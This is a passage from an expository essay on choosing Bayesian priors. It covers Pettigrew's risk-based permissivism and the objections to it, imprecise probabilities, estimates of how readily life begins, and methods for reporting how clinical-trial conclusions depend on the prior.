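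Across all people, the criterion rules out almost no priors. It permits any prior for someone whose weights are that prior's credences, arranged from highest to lowest. However, as Pettigrew explains in the blog post *Taking risks and picking priors*, if all the weights must be above zero, the criterion rules out priors that give any possibility a credence of zero. He favours this condition because without it a person could be indifferent between two options when one is never worse and sometimes better.

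Pettigrew suspects that some attitudes to risk are too extreme to be rational, such as preferring a gamble that pays 1,000,000 in one case out of three, and nothing in the other two, to a certain 999,998. Excluding these attitudes would also rule out the most extreme priors, but he knows of no argument that shows where to draw the line. Another post, *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)*, describes the result as wide permissivism between people and narrow permissivism within one person.

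The criterion also depends on how finely a person divides the possibilities. Suppose one option pays 1, 1 and 0 in three cases, and another pays 1, 0 and 0. If only the amounts matter and not the cases in which they occur, the first option is as good as one that pays 0, 1 and 1. Merging the last two cases reduces that option to 0 and 1, and the second option to 1 and 0. These look equally good, which implies that the first and second options are too, yet the first pays more in one case and never pays less. Pettigrew avoids the contradiction by accepting that merging cases can make a difference. A cautious person who divides the possibilities into "theory 1" and "not theory 1" therefore starts with a credence of a half in theory 1, not the third they would give it as one of three theories. This is the old difficulty with the principle of indifference.

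### Learning from experience

An urn contains four balls, either one green and three purple or three green and one purple. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. The two possible contents and the results of the two draws make eight possibilities, and a cautious or neutral person must give each a credence of 1/8. If the first ball is green, four possibilities remain and are still equally probable, so the person's credences that the urn is mostly green and that the next ball will be green both stay at 0.5. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold raised this problem for Pettigrew's earlier work in 2019, and Rudolf Carnap had faced it decades before when he tried to identify uniquely rational priors.

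A person can learn from the first draw if their prior matches the known chances of drawing a green ball, 1/4 from one urn and 3/4 from the other. If they start with equal credence in each urn, drawing a green ball raises their credence that the urn is mostly green to 0.75 and their credence that the next ball will be green to 0.625. But the criterion permits this prior only for someone bold enough to put 9/16 of their weight on the two best cases out of eight. If the urn held either one or seven green balls out of eight, the share would have to be 49/64.

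Schwarz calls this failure to learn part of the biggest flaw in Pettigrew's account. In his example, a person stranded on an island finds that the first 17 birds are all green. The person should expect the next bird to be green too, but a cautious person who gives every sequence of colours the same prior credence has no reason to expect this.

Bold people have the opposite problem, because they are allowed to rearrange a sensible prior into an absurd one. The prior that learns from the urn contains the number 9/32 twice, 3/32 four times and 1/32 twice. The same weights permit all 420 ways of distributing these numbers over the eight possibilities, but only one matches the known chances. Another swaps the numbers for the two urns, so that drawing a green ball lowers the credence in the mostly green urn from 0.5 to 0.25. Schwarz adds that a suitably rearranged prior would let someone conclude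 from a walk in the rain that Russia had invaded Mongolia.

Pettigrew's main reply is that, whichever urn is in use, its chances give the learning prior a higher expected accuracy than the uniform one, with a Brier penalty of 0.805 compared with 0.875. A bold person can cite this in defence of the learning prior. Pettigrew also considers a revised criterion that applies the weights to these expected accuracies instead of the actual ones. Under it, cautious and neutral people start with equal credences in the two urns and learn normally. But he isn't confident that it is better than the original, so he lets people use either and accepts that a person who never learns from experience can be rational.

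This reply works well for urns but not for most of science. Schwarz objects that in many cases where people ought to learn from experience, there are no well-defined chances. For a theory such as supersymmetry, nobody knows a chance of success that could serve the same role as the urn's contents. Even with the urn, the reply assumes that everyone already regards the two draws as independent. Someone who thinks that drawing a green ball might change the chances for the next draw can respect every possible chance and still treat a green ball as evidence for purple ones.

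Schwarz traces the problem to the assumption, which he calls "insane", that only the amounts matter and not the cases in which they occur. He thinks a rational person should give less weight to far-fetched possibilities from the start. He also notices that Pettigrew's conditions are met by another rule, which gives every possibility an equal probability and then adjusts for risk. With a fixed list of possibilities, the two rules rank options identically as long as all the weights are positive. Pettigrew's criterion therefore begins with something very like equal probabilities, even though it officially uses no probabilities.

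Some philosophers would accept these consequences. De Canson's *Why Subjectivism?* defends the view that rational credences need only obey the laws of probability and respect the evidence. Most Bayesians reject this as too permissive, because it allows someone to be nearly certain that the sun will not rise tomorrow. De Canson replies that these critics judge credences by how well they serve an aim, such as accuracy or successful action. If rationality instead depends on what a person's means of inquiry can establish, the objection loses its force. Pettigrew cannot easily use this defence, because his argument begins with the aim of accuracy.

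### An alternative with fewer priors

In *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*, Schwarz keeps the idea that attitudes to risk help to determine priors, but restricts the choice to priors that already give far-fetched possibilities a low credence. After seeing 17 green birds, a cautious person might have a credence of 0.8 that the next one will be green, and a bolder person 0.9. People whose attitudes to risk changed would become more or less cautious, but would never switch from confidence in a hypothesis to confidence in its opposite.

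This model needs measures of accuracy that are not strictly proper. One of Schwarz's examples penalises a prior by the cube of the distance between 1 and its credence in the truth, which penalises large errors especially heavily. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.9 in one of two possibilities expects 0.75 to be more accurate. After moving to 0.75, they would move to 0.63 and eventually approach 0.5. If the penalty is the distance itself, the person moves from 0.9 straight to certainty. Schwarz considers both endpoints irrational, so he would probably exclude both measures.

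His model avoids the absurd priors, but only because someone has already excluded them. Attitudes to risk then account for the difference between 0.8 and 0.9, while most of the narrowing comes from a separate judgement about which possibilities are far-fetched. People can agree that the sun will rise, but they would agree less readily on whether it is far-fetched to suppose that no new particles exist between the Higgs scale and the Planck scale.

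### Do the weights measure an attitude to risk?

Schwarz also doubts that the weights represent attitudes to risk, as Pettigrew says they do. A person might enjoy taking risks but believe that they are unlucky, and so expect the worst case whenever they gamble. Their choices would then reflect a large weight on the worst case because of a belief about the world, not a dislike of risk.

The weights can't express some ordinary attitudes either. Suppose someone prefers an option that pays $10,000 or $900,000 to one that loses $10,000 or pays $1,000,000, because they want to avoid a loss. If every dollar is worth the same to them, their weight for the best case must be below 1/6. The same person might prefer an option that pays $8,000 or $20,000 to one that pays $10,000 or $12,000, since neither involves a loss. That preference requires a weight above 1/5, so no single weight fits both.

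Babic (2025), in an otherwise favourable review of *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, asks whether people can choose their beliefs, since a rule for choosing a prior can't guide them if they can't. Babic instead treats epistemic risk as a property of credences that other people can assess. A credence of 0.9 has a Brier penalty of 0.01 if the proposition is true and 0.81 if it is false, so it is very risky. A credence of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 either way and carries the least risk. This makes it possible to compare two people's credences without assuming that either person chose them, but it doesn't show which credence anyone should have.

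Babic is also unconvinced by Pettigrew's answer to another objection. If a bold person may adopt any of six priors, it seems that they may also switch between them without new evidence. Pettigrew replies that the person would expect the switch to make their credences less accurate. For example, someone with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 expects a Brier penalty of 0.62 from keeping them and 0.80 from reversing their order. But Pettigrew considers it neither rational nor irrational to abandon one's credences altogether and choose a new prior, perhaps after a psychological crisis. Babic finds it hard to distinguish this from the switch that Pettigrew forbids.

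If a conspiracy theory predicts a cover-up, official denials are almost as probable under it as under the ordinary explanation, so they do little to lower a believer's credence. If a person starts with a credence of 0.9 and hears ten independent denials, each with a probability of 0.95 if there is a conspiracy and 1 if there is not, their credence falls only to 0.84. Pettigrew accepts that a person with a consistent theory of this kind may be rational. He argues that it would still be wrong to act on it, for example by destroying vaccines, because people should consider the attitudes to risk of everyone their actions affect. Babic finds this sensible but wanted more discussion of whether the belief itself is defective.

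### A judgement about science or a taste for risk

Optimism about theory building is a judgement about how often scientists miss the right explanation, so a field's track record can correct it. An attitude to epistemic risk is not a factual judgement that a record could correct. Even if someone's bold prior turns out to be badly inaccurate, that does not show they were wrong to take the risk.

The two can even conflict. If ten theories in a field have all passed their tests, someone with a flat prior over the success rate gives the next theory a 11/12 probability of passing. But someone cautious in Pettigrew's sense, who applies his original criterion to every possible sequence of passes and failures, must treat all the sequences as equally probable. They still give the next theory a probability of 1/2, and would do so after any record of success, so they can never become optimistic about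 theory building.

A fixed attitude to risk also does not require anyone to treat similar questions alike. A gives a probability of about 1 per cent to an unconceived explanation of the converging couplings. If the possibilities are the 128 theories in Dawid and Wells's model, the weights that permit A's prior also permit a prior that gives this explanation about 99 per cent and leaves everything else unchanged. A's final credence in supersymmetry would then be 0.12 instead of 0.61. Pettigrew's criterion allows this difference without any reason, but consistency of attitude requires a reason for it.

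Pettigrew derives his criterion from explicit axioms, whereas Dawid and Wells state theirs as a guideline. But his criterion mainly permits people with the same evidence to start from different priors, and explains why this can be rational. It was never meant to bring them closer together. Consistency of attitude has a better claim to being a principled constraint on priors, because it connects a person's answers to different questions and makes the judgement behind them testable against evidence. It still works only if people's priors allow them to learn from a track record, and the record cannot supply those priors.

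The difference would matter to a committee deciding whether to fund a new collider. If A and C disagreed about how often physicists overlook explanations, the committee could ask them to defend their estimates and give more weight to the one that fits the record better. If they differed only in their attitudes to epistemic risk, no record would help it choose between them, and on Pettigrew's view it should consider how much risk the people affected by its decision would accept.

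## Working with a set of priors

A funding committee that cannot choose between A's priors and C's can keep every prior it considers defensible, update each by Bayes's theorem, and report the lowest and highest posteriors. Suppose that the defensible priors for a theory run from 0.05 to 0.5 and that the evidence favors the theory with a Bayes factor of 10. The lowest prior corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, which the evidence raises to 10 to 19, a posterior of 0.34. The highest corresponds to even odds, which rise to 10 to 1, a posterior of 0.91. The committee only has to calculate these two posteriors, because a higher prior always gives a higher posterior when the Bayes factor is the same for every prior.

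The interval has widened from 0.45 to 0.56, which can happen with moderate evidence when the gap in log odds stays constant. A Bayes factor of 1,000 would narrow it to between 0.98 and 0.999. But the committee has learned something even from the weaker evidence, since the lowest credence has risen almost sevenfold.

If the committee also disagrees about the likelihoods, it can combine every defensible prior with every defensible Bayes factor. With Bayes factors from 5 to 20, the posteriors run from 0.21 to 0.95.

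### A check on a conclusion, or a state of belief

The statistician James Berger uses sets of priors to check whether a conclusion is robust. On this view, a person could in principle settle on a single prior, but nobody has the time or self-knowledge to state one exactly, so the set contains the priors that might be the right one. If they all lead to much the same conclusion, the analyst can stop. If they don't, the analyst has to think harder about the prior, collect more data or report the range of conclusions.

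Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce hold that a set of priors can be what a person believes, even after unlimited reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an argument for this using two coins, one known to be fair and the other with an unknown bias. A single prior is likely to give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, although there is good evidence for the first number and none for the second. A set can give 0.5 for the fair coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the other. Benétreau-Dupin's *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (2014) makes a similar case in cosmology, where a supposedly neutral prior can turn a lack of knowledge into a definite conclusion.

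Defenders of a single prior reply that it does distinguish the two coins, because a hundred more tosses would hardly change the credence for the fair coin but could greatly change the credence for the other. This answers the charge that a single prior treats the coins alike, but it doesn't show that someone with no evidence about a coin must start from 0.5.

### Epsilon-contamination

An analyst may have one prior that seems about right without trusting it completely. Berger and other statisticians represent this doubt with an epsilon-contamination class, which contains every prior of the form

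(1 − ε) × π₀ + ε × q

Here π₀ is the base prior, q can be any prior at all, and ε is the share of the probability that the analyst is unsure how to distribute. Let m be the probability of the evidence under the base prior and a the part of m that comes from hypothesis H, so that the base posterior is a/m. Let L_in be the highest likelihood of any version of H, and L_out the highest likelihood of any alternative. The posterior of H then has the bounds

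lowest = (1 − ε)a / [(1 − ε)m + ε × L_out]

highest = [(1 − ε)a + ε × L_in] / [(1 − ε)m + ε × L_in]

The value is lowest when q puts all its probability on the alternative that best fits the evidence, and highest when q puts it all on the version of H that best fits the evidence.

For example, a theory might have a base prior of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.9. A rival has a prior of 0.2 and a likelihood of 0.3, and the catch-all has a prior of 0.4 and an estimated likelihood of 0.3. Then a is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, m is 0.36 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.54, and the base posterior is 0.36 / 0.54, or about 0.67. L_out is 1 because the catch-all might include a theory that makes the evidence certain.

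| ε | Lowest posterior | Highest posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row admits every prior, including 0 and 1, which no evidence can change, so the calculation returns the whole range from 0 to 1 whatever the data are. To get an informative answer, the analyst has to exclude some priors.

Even a small ε can matter a great deal for a theory with a free parameter. If the base prior is flat from 0 to 100 and a measurement falls between 3 and 4, the evidence has a probability of 0.01. With ε at 0.1, that probability can be anywhere from 0.009 to 0.109, because q may put none or all of its probability between 3 and 4. The Bayes factor is then uncertain by a factor of about 12, compared with about 2 if the theory had allowed only values from 0 to 10. Few people would defend a prior concentrated where the data later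 fell, so statisticians often restrict q, for example to priors with a single peak in the same place as the base prior.

### Removing inconsistent combinations

Requiring consistent optimism or pessimism also excludes priors from the set. Suppose that one coincidence favours a theory and another favours its only rival. Unconceived explanations limit the Bayes factors to 1/u₁ and 1/u₂, and defensible values of both u₁ and u₂ run from 0.01 to 0.1. The combined Bayes factor for the theory is u₂/u₁. If the two values can vary separately, it runs from 0.1 to 10, and a prior of 0.5 becomes a posterior between 0.09 and 0.91. Anyone who is equally optimistic about both coincidences has u₁ equal to u₂, which narrows that range to a single posterior of 0.5.

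Requiring consistent optimism or pessimism does not narrow the interval if both coincidences favour the theory. The combined Bayes factor then runs from 100 to 10,000, and a prior of 0.001 becomes a posterior between 0.09 and 0.91. The consistent pessimist and the consistent optimist are at the two ends of this range, so the requirement excludes only people in between.

The final credences in Dawid and Wells's model of supersymmetry behave in the second way. If the priors for supersymmetry and unification, and the probabilities of unconceived explanations for the unified families and the converging couplings, all vary separately between A's values and C's, the lowest final credence is still C's 0.19 and the highest is still A's 0.61. Each unconceived explanation makes supersymmetry less necessary, so a mixed attitude always gives a result between those of the two consistent agents. Requiring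 a consistent attitude here excludes many of the priors but does not narrow the range of conclusions.

### Dilation

If a set of priors represents what a person believes, it can respond to new evidence in ways that look odd. One example is dilation, where the interval for a hypothesis widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. The interval from 0.05 to 0.5 didn't dilate in this sense, because equally strong evidence against the theory would have narrowed it to between 0.005 and 0.09.

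The philosopher Roger White devised an example of true dilation. A friend knows whether a statement X is true. On the heads side of a fair coin, the friend writes "X" if X is true and "not X" if it is false. The friend writes the other label on the tails side, then paints over the coin so that only the writing shows. You know little about X, and your credences in it run from 0.1 to 0.9. Before the toss, every prior in your set gives heads a probability of 0.5.

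The coin lands with "X" facing up. It has landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so the probability of heads is now whatever probability you gave to X, and your interval for heads is 0.1 to 0.9. If "not X" had landed facing up, the probability of heads would have been 1 minus the probability of X, and the interval would have been the same. White objects that you knew beforehand that you would end up with this interval, so it seems you should have had it from the start.

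The main reply is that the evidence looks irrelevant only because the interval doesn't show how each prior responds to it. If a prior gives X a probability of 0.9, seeing "X" raises the probability of heads to 0.9, and seeing "not X" lowers it to 0.1. If a prior gives X a probability of 0.1, the effects are reversed. The writing is irrelevant to heads only for someone whose credence in X is exactly 0.5. The two outcomes therefore lead to different sets of credences with the same endpoints. Every prior in the set still equals the average of its possible posteriors, as ordinary Bayesian reasoning requires.

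Dilation still causes problems despite this explanation. The statistician I. J. Good showed that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for a person with a single prior. Dilation partly undermines that result for a person with a set of priors. It also makes the width of an interval an unreliable measure of how little someone knows.

Some researchers attribute dilation to the updating rule instead. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, point out that a set may dilate under one rule but not another. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) adds a level of credences about credences, and proposes that dilation at the lower level is then not a real problem.

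### Inertia

Evidence may never narrow a set of priors that starts completely open. Suppose the set contains every prior strictly between 0 and 1, and we observe evidence with a Bayes factor of 1,000. A prior of about 1 in 99,000 then gives a posterior of 0.01, and every other posterior between 0 and 1 likewise comes from some prior in the set. The interval still runs from 0 to 1, even though the evidence has multiplied the odds for each prior by 1,000.

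Excluding extreme credences is not enough to prevent this, as Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proves for a coin of unknown bias. Suppose that every prior must give heads on the next toss a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and that 1,000 tosses produce 500 heads. One permitted prior behaves as though its owner had already seen 35,000 tosses with 30,100 heads. Its credence in heads starts at 0.86, and the 1,000 real tosses lower it only to

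(30,100 + 500) / (35,000 + 1,000) = 0.85

Other priors are as stubborn at the opposite end, so the interval never shrinks below its original width.

Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of imaginary heads to imaginary tails. But that only restricts the starting credences again, so Vallinder's theorem applies to this limit too. The number of imaginary tosses has to be limited instead. If no prior may count for more than ten imaginary tosses, the interval after the 1,000 actual tosses is 0.496 to 0.504.

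Joyce accepts inertia in such cases, because someone who truly knows nothing about a coin also doesn't know what a run of heads would show about it. Vallinder replies that inertia would then affect almost every belief. Joyce wants people to keep all the credences that their evidence permits, and before any evidence comes in, that means almost all possible credences. A person who started with that set could never become confident that the next raven will be black.

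Walley answers that a completely open set of priors is a trivial model of ignorance that nobody should expect to be useful, but that a nearly open set still allows learning from evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, also argues that inertia does not affect a large class of sets. The minimum prior that Dawid and Wells set for serious theories allows learning in the same way. If every prior is at least 0.01, a Bayes factor of 1,000 raises every posterior to at least 0.91.

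Vallinder objects that any such limit goes beyond the evidence, the same complaint that defenders of sets make about using a single prior. The objection is fair against Joyce's position but has little force against Berger's, because an analyst checking a conclusion only wants to know what follows from the priors that somebody would seriously defend.

Sets of priors can also lead to worse decisions when they do respond to evidence. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, simulated players who bet on coins of unknown bias. In each game, a player saw four new tosses and could then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain. Over 1,000 games and five biases, a player with a single flat prior won more on average than players with sets of priors, who used nine decision rules. The sets changed more slowly in response to small samples, so the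 players using them bet wrongly or abstained when the evidence was already good enough to act on. Part of the single prior's advantage may come from the choice of coins, since the five biases were evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9, which suits a flat prior. Radzvilas and colleagues conclude that representing ignorance more faithfully can lead to worse decisions, but not that people should give up sets.

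### How readily does life begin?

The origin of life is a good test of these methods because there is only one known case. The earth had liquid water about 4.4 billion years ago, and life appeared within a few hundred million years. This early appearance may be weaker evidence that life starts easily under suitable conditions than many scientists have thought. If intelligent observers usually take billions of years to evolve, they can only find themselves on planets where life began early, even if life rarely begins.

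Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, treat the origin of life as a random event with a constant rate r per billion years. Let t₁ be the longest time life can have taken to appear on the earth, and t₂ the time within which it had to appear if observers were to exist by now. The likelihood is

P(early start | r) = (1 − e^(−r × t₁)) / (1 − e^(−r × t₂))

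If r is very large, the likelihood is 1. If r is very small, life almost certainly began only once, at a random moment within t₂, and the likelihood is t₁/t₂. The early start can therefore never favour a high rate over a low one by more than a factor of about t₂/t₁. In a scenario that Spiegel and Turner call optimistic, t₁ is 0.2 billion years and t₂ is 3 billion, so the limit is 15. In a conservative one, the times are 0.8 and 0.9 billion years, and the limit is 1.1.

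They then try three priors, which are flat in the rate r, in its logarithm and in the average waiting time 1/r. All three cover rates up to 1,000 per billion years, and the last two start at 0.001. For the optimistic scenario, the table gives the credence that r is below 1, which would mean that life takes more than a billion years on average to arise. Spiegel and Turner report the 0.12 figure, and the other posteriors follow from their likelihood.

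| Prior | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in r | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Flat in the logarithm of r | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Flat in 1/r | 0.999 | 0.994 |

A set containing all three priors gives probabilities from almost 0 to almost 1, both before and after the evidence. Spiegel and Turner also trace an earlier claim that life is probably common, made by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis in 2002, to a hidden prior much like the one in the first row.

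Spiegel and Turner prefer the logarithmic prior, but its lower limit matters too. If they lower it from 0.001 to 10⁻²², at which life would arise about once in the observable universe, the 0.12 becomes roughly 0.4. Someone who keeps only logarithmic priors therefore still has a wide range.

### Odds that do not depend on the rate's prior

In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) looks for a result that people with very different priors could accept. Spiegel and Turner had fixed the time that intelligence takes to evolve. Kipping instead treats the rate at which intelligence evolves as a separate unknown, and requires both life and intelligence to arise while the earth is habitable, a period T of about 5.3 billion years. He compares only the extreme cases, in which each step is either very fast or very slow. We can rule out the cases where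 intelligence evolves very fast, because it took about 4 billion years on earth.

That leaves fast or slow origins of life, with slow evolution afterwards. Let t be the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life. The actual origin may have been earlier, so each of the two waiting times is uncertain by t. If both steps are slow, every pair of waiting times that fits into T is equally probable. These pairs form a triangle with an area of T²/2, and those that match the earth's history form a region with an area of t², which gives a likelihood of 2t²/T². If life begins almost at once, only the second waiting time matters, and the likelihood is t/T. The Bayes factor for a fast origin is therefore

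(t/T) / (2t²/T²) = T / (2t)

The formula changes slightly if t is above about 0.9 billion years. If intelligence evolves somewhat faster than the slow extreme, the Bayes factor is higher, so the formula gives a minimum.

The result depends on the oldest accepted trace of life. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) added a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all present life lived about 4.2 billion years ago. The last column of the table applies each Bayes factor to priors from 0.05 to 0.5 for a fast origin.

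| Evidence of life | Age in billions of years | Minimum Bayes factor | Posteriors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils, Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 | 0.13 to 0.74 |
| Fossil microbial mats, Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 | 0.17 to 0.79 |
| Carbon in zircon crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 8.7 | 0.31 to 0.90 |
| Last common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 | 0.41 to 0.93 |

Kipping calls the last result strong evidence because the factor exceeds the conventional threshold of 10. It stays above 10 however much longer the biosphere lasts, but could fall to 9 if life began on Mars and travelled to the earth. The uncertainty in the ancestor's date alone means the factor could be anywhere from about 10 to 18, and Kipping warns that the date may not hold up under further scrutiny. The result also applies only to planets like the young earth, which may be rare.

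The Bayes factor here holds across priors. In the 2020 paper, Kipping goes further and describes a fast origin as at least three times more likely than a slow one whatever the priors. That is true only for someone who starts with even odds between the two. Someone with a prior of 0.01 for a fast origin ends at 0.12, even with the new date. The comparison also treats all slow rates alike. The evidence counts no more heavily against life arising once in the observable universe than against a waiting time of a few hundred billion years.

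Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, explain that published likelihoods differ because some authors take the present date and the existence of observers as given, while others count one or both as evidence. If life took 0.5 billion years to appear, the best-fitting rate is favoured over very low rates by a factor of about 3 when only that time counts as evidence, and by about 7 when the present date also counts and the planet is habitable for 10 billion years. Counting the existence of observers penalises only rates so low that life would probably have arisen nowhere, which means rates below about 10⁻⁷ per billion years if there are a million habitable planets. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life's early start does not exclude pessimistic answers.

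Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, gives our existence much more weight. The time life needs to arise depends on chemistry, while the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star, so Whitmire expects the two to differ greatly. If life usually needs much longer than a planet stays habitable, it had less than a 1 in 10 chance of arising on the earth, which yields a Bayes factor above 10 for an easy origin. But the 1 in 10 is Whitmire's assumption about what a hard origin means, and Whitmire considers only the earth. If there are many similar planets, observers will probably exist somewhere even if life has a small chance on each planet, and they will all find that life began on theirs.

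A second, independent origin of life would be much more informative, because observers could exist without finding one. Spiegel and Turner consider life on Mars that arose independently of life on earth, within half a billion years of Mars becoming habitable. Discovering it would multiply the likelihood of a rate r by 1 − e^(−0.5r), which approaches zero as r does. The discovery would favour a high rate over a rate of 0.001 by a further factor of 2,000, and over a rate of 10⁻¹¹, about one origin per galaxy, by a further 200 billion.

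## Reporting how far a conclusion depends on the prior

A range of posteriors does not show which prior leads to which conclusion. A physicist who hears that credences in supersymmetry run from 0.19 to 0.61 can't tell what credence their own prior would lead to, or how unusual a prior would have to be to give a credence outside the range. Statisticians have several ways to supply this information, developed mostly for fields where data are easier to get. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) write in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* that even in those fields researchers seldom publish such checks, and they suspect that the available tools are too awkward to use.

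### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

In 1994, the statisticians David Spiegelhalter, Laurence Freedman and Mahesh Parmar proposed analysing a clinical trial with two priors, a sceptic's and an enthusiast's. Both are bell curves based on the benefit the trial aims to detect. The sceptic's is centred on no effect and gives a 5 per cent probability to a benefit at least that large. The enthusiast's is centred on the benefit the trial aims to detect and gives a 5 per cent probability to no benefit or harm. A favourable result should be strong enough to persuade the sceptic, and an unfavourable one strong enough to persuade the enthusiast.

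Bell curves keep the arithmetic short. If the prior has centre m and standard deviation s₀, and the trial gives an estimate x with standard error s, the posterior is another bell curve with

centre = (m/s₀² + x/s²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s²)

standard deviation = 1 / √(1/s₀² + 1/s²)

Suppose a trial aims to detect a 10-point improvement on a recovery scale. Both priors then have a standard deviation of 6.1. If the trial finds an improvement of 6 points with a standard error of 3, the sceptic's probability that the treatment helps is 0.96 and the enthusiast's is 0.99. A trial with a quarter as many patients would have a standard error of 6. The same 6-point improvement would then give probabilities of 0.76 and 0.97, so doctors could still reasonably disagree.

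*Bayesian Re-analysis of Two-Year Outcomes in the Platelet-Rich Plasma in Achilles Tendon* applies this method to PATH-2, a trial of injections made from patients' own blood for a torn Achilles tendon. The table shows the difference in recovery scores after two years. A positive number favours the injection, and 8 points is the smallest difference that matters to patients. The last column corrects the published values for the neutral and pessimistic priors, which are ten times too high.

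| Prior (centre, standard deviation) | Posterior difference | Probability of any benefit | Probability of at least 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (0, 1,000) | −0.75 | 0.38 | 0.00016 |
| Neutral (0, 4) | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.00002 |
| Optimistic (2, 4) | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.00006 |
| Pessimistic (−2, 4) | −1.09 | 0.30 | 0.000006 |

The prior affects whether the injection seems to help at all, but under every prior a worthwhile benefit is extremely improbable. The optimistic prior is rather mild, since it is centred on 2 points and so makes an 8-point benefit unlikely. An enthusiastic prior of the 1994 kind, centred on 8 points, would give a probability of 0.68 for some benefit but only 0.0007 for a worthwhile one. The negative conclusion therefore holds even under a much more optimistic prior than the published one.

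The STRESS trial gave 1,200 infants either a steroid or a placebo during heart surgery, and the original analysis found no significant difference (p = 0.14). *A Bayesian re-analysis of the STRESS trial* (Hill, Koerner and colleagues, 2026) put the probability that the steroid helps at 92 per cent. It used nine priors, made by combining three opinions about the steroid with three strengths of belief. With all nine, benefit came out more probable than harm, and with eight the probability of benefit was above 80 per cent.

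The prior explains little of this change in tone. With a nearly flat prior, a p-value of 0.14 already corresponds to a probability of about 93 per cent that the effect is in the observed direction. The two analyses use different standards of proof, and the 92 per cent is the probability of any benefit, however small.

### Bayes factors without a prior

Some readers don't want anybody else's prior. Barlow (2019), in *Practical statistics for particle physics*, a set of lectures for doctoral students, complains that a Bayesian result mixes an experiment with its author's "irrational prior prejudices", when readers have prejudices of their own. Reporting only the Bayes factor avoids this. A graph makes the factor easier to use, with the prior p along the bottom and the posterior up the side:

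posterior = Bp / (1 − p + Bp)

For a Bayes factor B of 10, the curve of posterior against prior probability rises steeply from zero, passes 0.09 at a prior of 0.01 and 0.53 at 0.1, and flattens out after reaching 0.91 at 0.5. Readers can find their own prior on the curve and read off the posterior. Because the curve is steepest at low priors, a given difference between priors changes the posterior most there.

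Without the graph, people may mistake a Bayes factor of 10 for posterior odds of 10 to 1, which is correct only if the prior odds were even. The graph does not cover priors on parameters within a theory, so if a theory has a free parameter, the report needs a second graph showing how the Bayes factor changes with the width of that parameter's prior, as it did in Fowlie's example of the falling ball.

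In Dawid and Wells's model, no single Bayes factor for supersymmetry applies to all the agents, even though they share every likelihood. The five findings that count after the collider multiply A's odds by 14, B's by 11 and C's by 4.6. These factors differ because the alternative to supersymmetry is a mixture that includes the Standard Model alone, unification alone and unconceived explanations, and each agent weights these differently. A report would therefore need a separate curve for each attitude.

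### Reverse Bayes

Reverse Bayes, which I. J. Good recommended in 1950, starts from a conclusion and works out the prior needed to reach it. The required prior odds are the target odds divided by the Bayes factor. A credence of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so if the Bayes factor is 10, the prior odds must be 1.9 to 1, which is a prior of about 0.66. Someone who started with a lower prior should not claim to be 95 per cent sure. If the Bayes factor is 100, a prior of about 0.16 is enough.

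Robert Matthews later adapted the method to clinical trials by asking how sceptical a doctor would have to be to remain unconvinced. Suppose the doctor's prior is a bell curve centred on no effect, and "unconvinced" means that the central 95 per cent of the posterior still includes zero. If z is the estimate divided by its standard error s, the doctor remains unconvinced when the prior's standard deviation is below

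s / √(z²/1.96² − 1)

In the invented trial that found a 6-point improvement with a standard error of 3, this limit is 14.8 points. That is more than twice the standard deviation of the 1994 sceptic, so a doctor with quite ordinary scepticism would remain unconvinced by the result. With a standard error of 2, the limit falls to 1.7 points, and only a doctor who was already 95 per cent sure that the effect was smaller than 3.4 points could remain unconvinced.

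A dispute over a septic shock trial shows how useful such a limit can be. In *Polymyxin B haemoadsorption in endotoxic septic shock (Tigris)*, Neyra, Legrand and colleagues (2026) tested a device that removes a bacterial toxin from the blood. The trial had 157 patients. They had decided to declare success if the probability that the device reduced deaths within 28 days reached 95 per cent, and they obtained 95.3 per cent.

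Their prior came from an earlier trial, EUPHRATES, which found no benefit overall. A later analysis identified a subgroup of patients who seemed to benefit, and Neyra and colleagues gave the data from a similar group 75 per cent of their weight. This prior alone put the probability of benefit at 94.2 per cent, and the new trial raised the odds only from about 16:1 to about 20:1. Without the earlier data, the probability would have been 79.7 per cent, according to the website Critical Care Reviews.

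NephJC's *Bayesian leash*, a commentary from an online journal club for kidney specialists, objects that the weight of 75 per cent was arbitrary. With a weight of 50 per cent, the probability of benefit falls to 89.9 per cent, and it reaches 95 per cent only with a weight of at least 72 per cent. NephJC also suggests that the choice of weight guaranteed the result. That goes too far, because Neyra and colleagues had published their plan in advance and a worse outcome in the new trial would have lowered the probability. But the 72 per cent threshold is useful because readers can see how much they have to rely on the earlier subgroup to accept the conclusion. For deaths within 90 days they can rely on it much less, since the new data alone give a probability of 98.4 per cent.

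A reverse calculation cannot show that the required prior is reasonable. Someone who likes the conclusion can adopt the prior that produces it, so a report should compare that prior with evidence from outside the trial.

### Power-scaling

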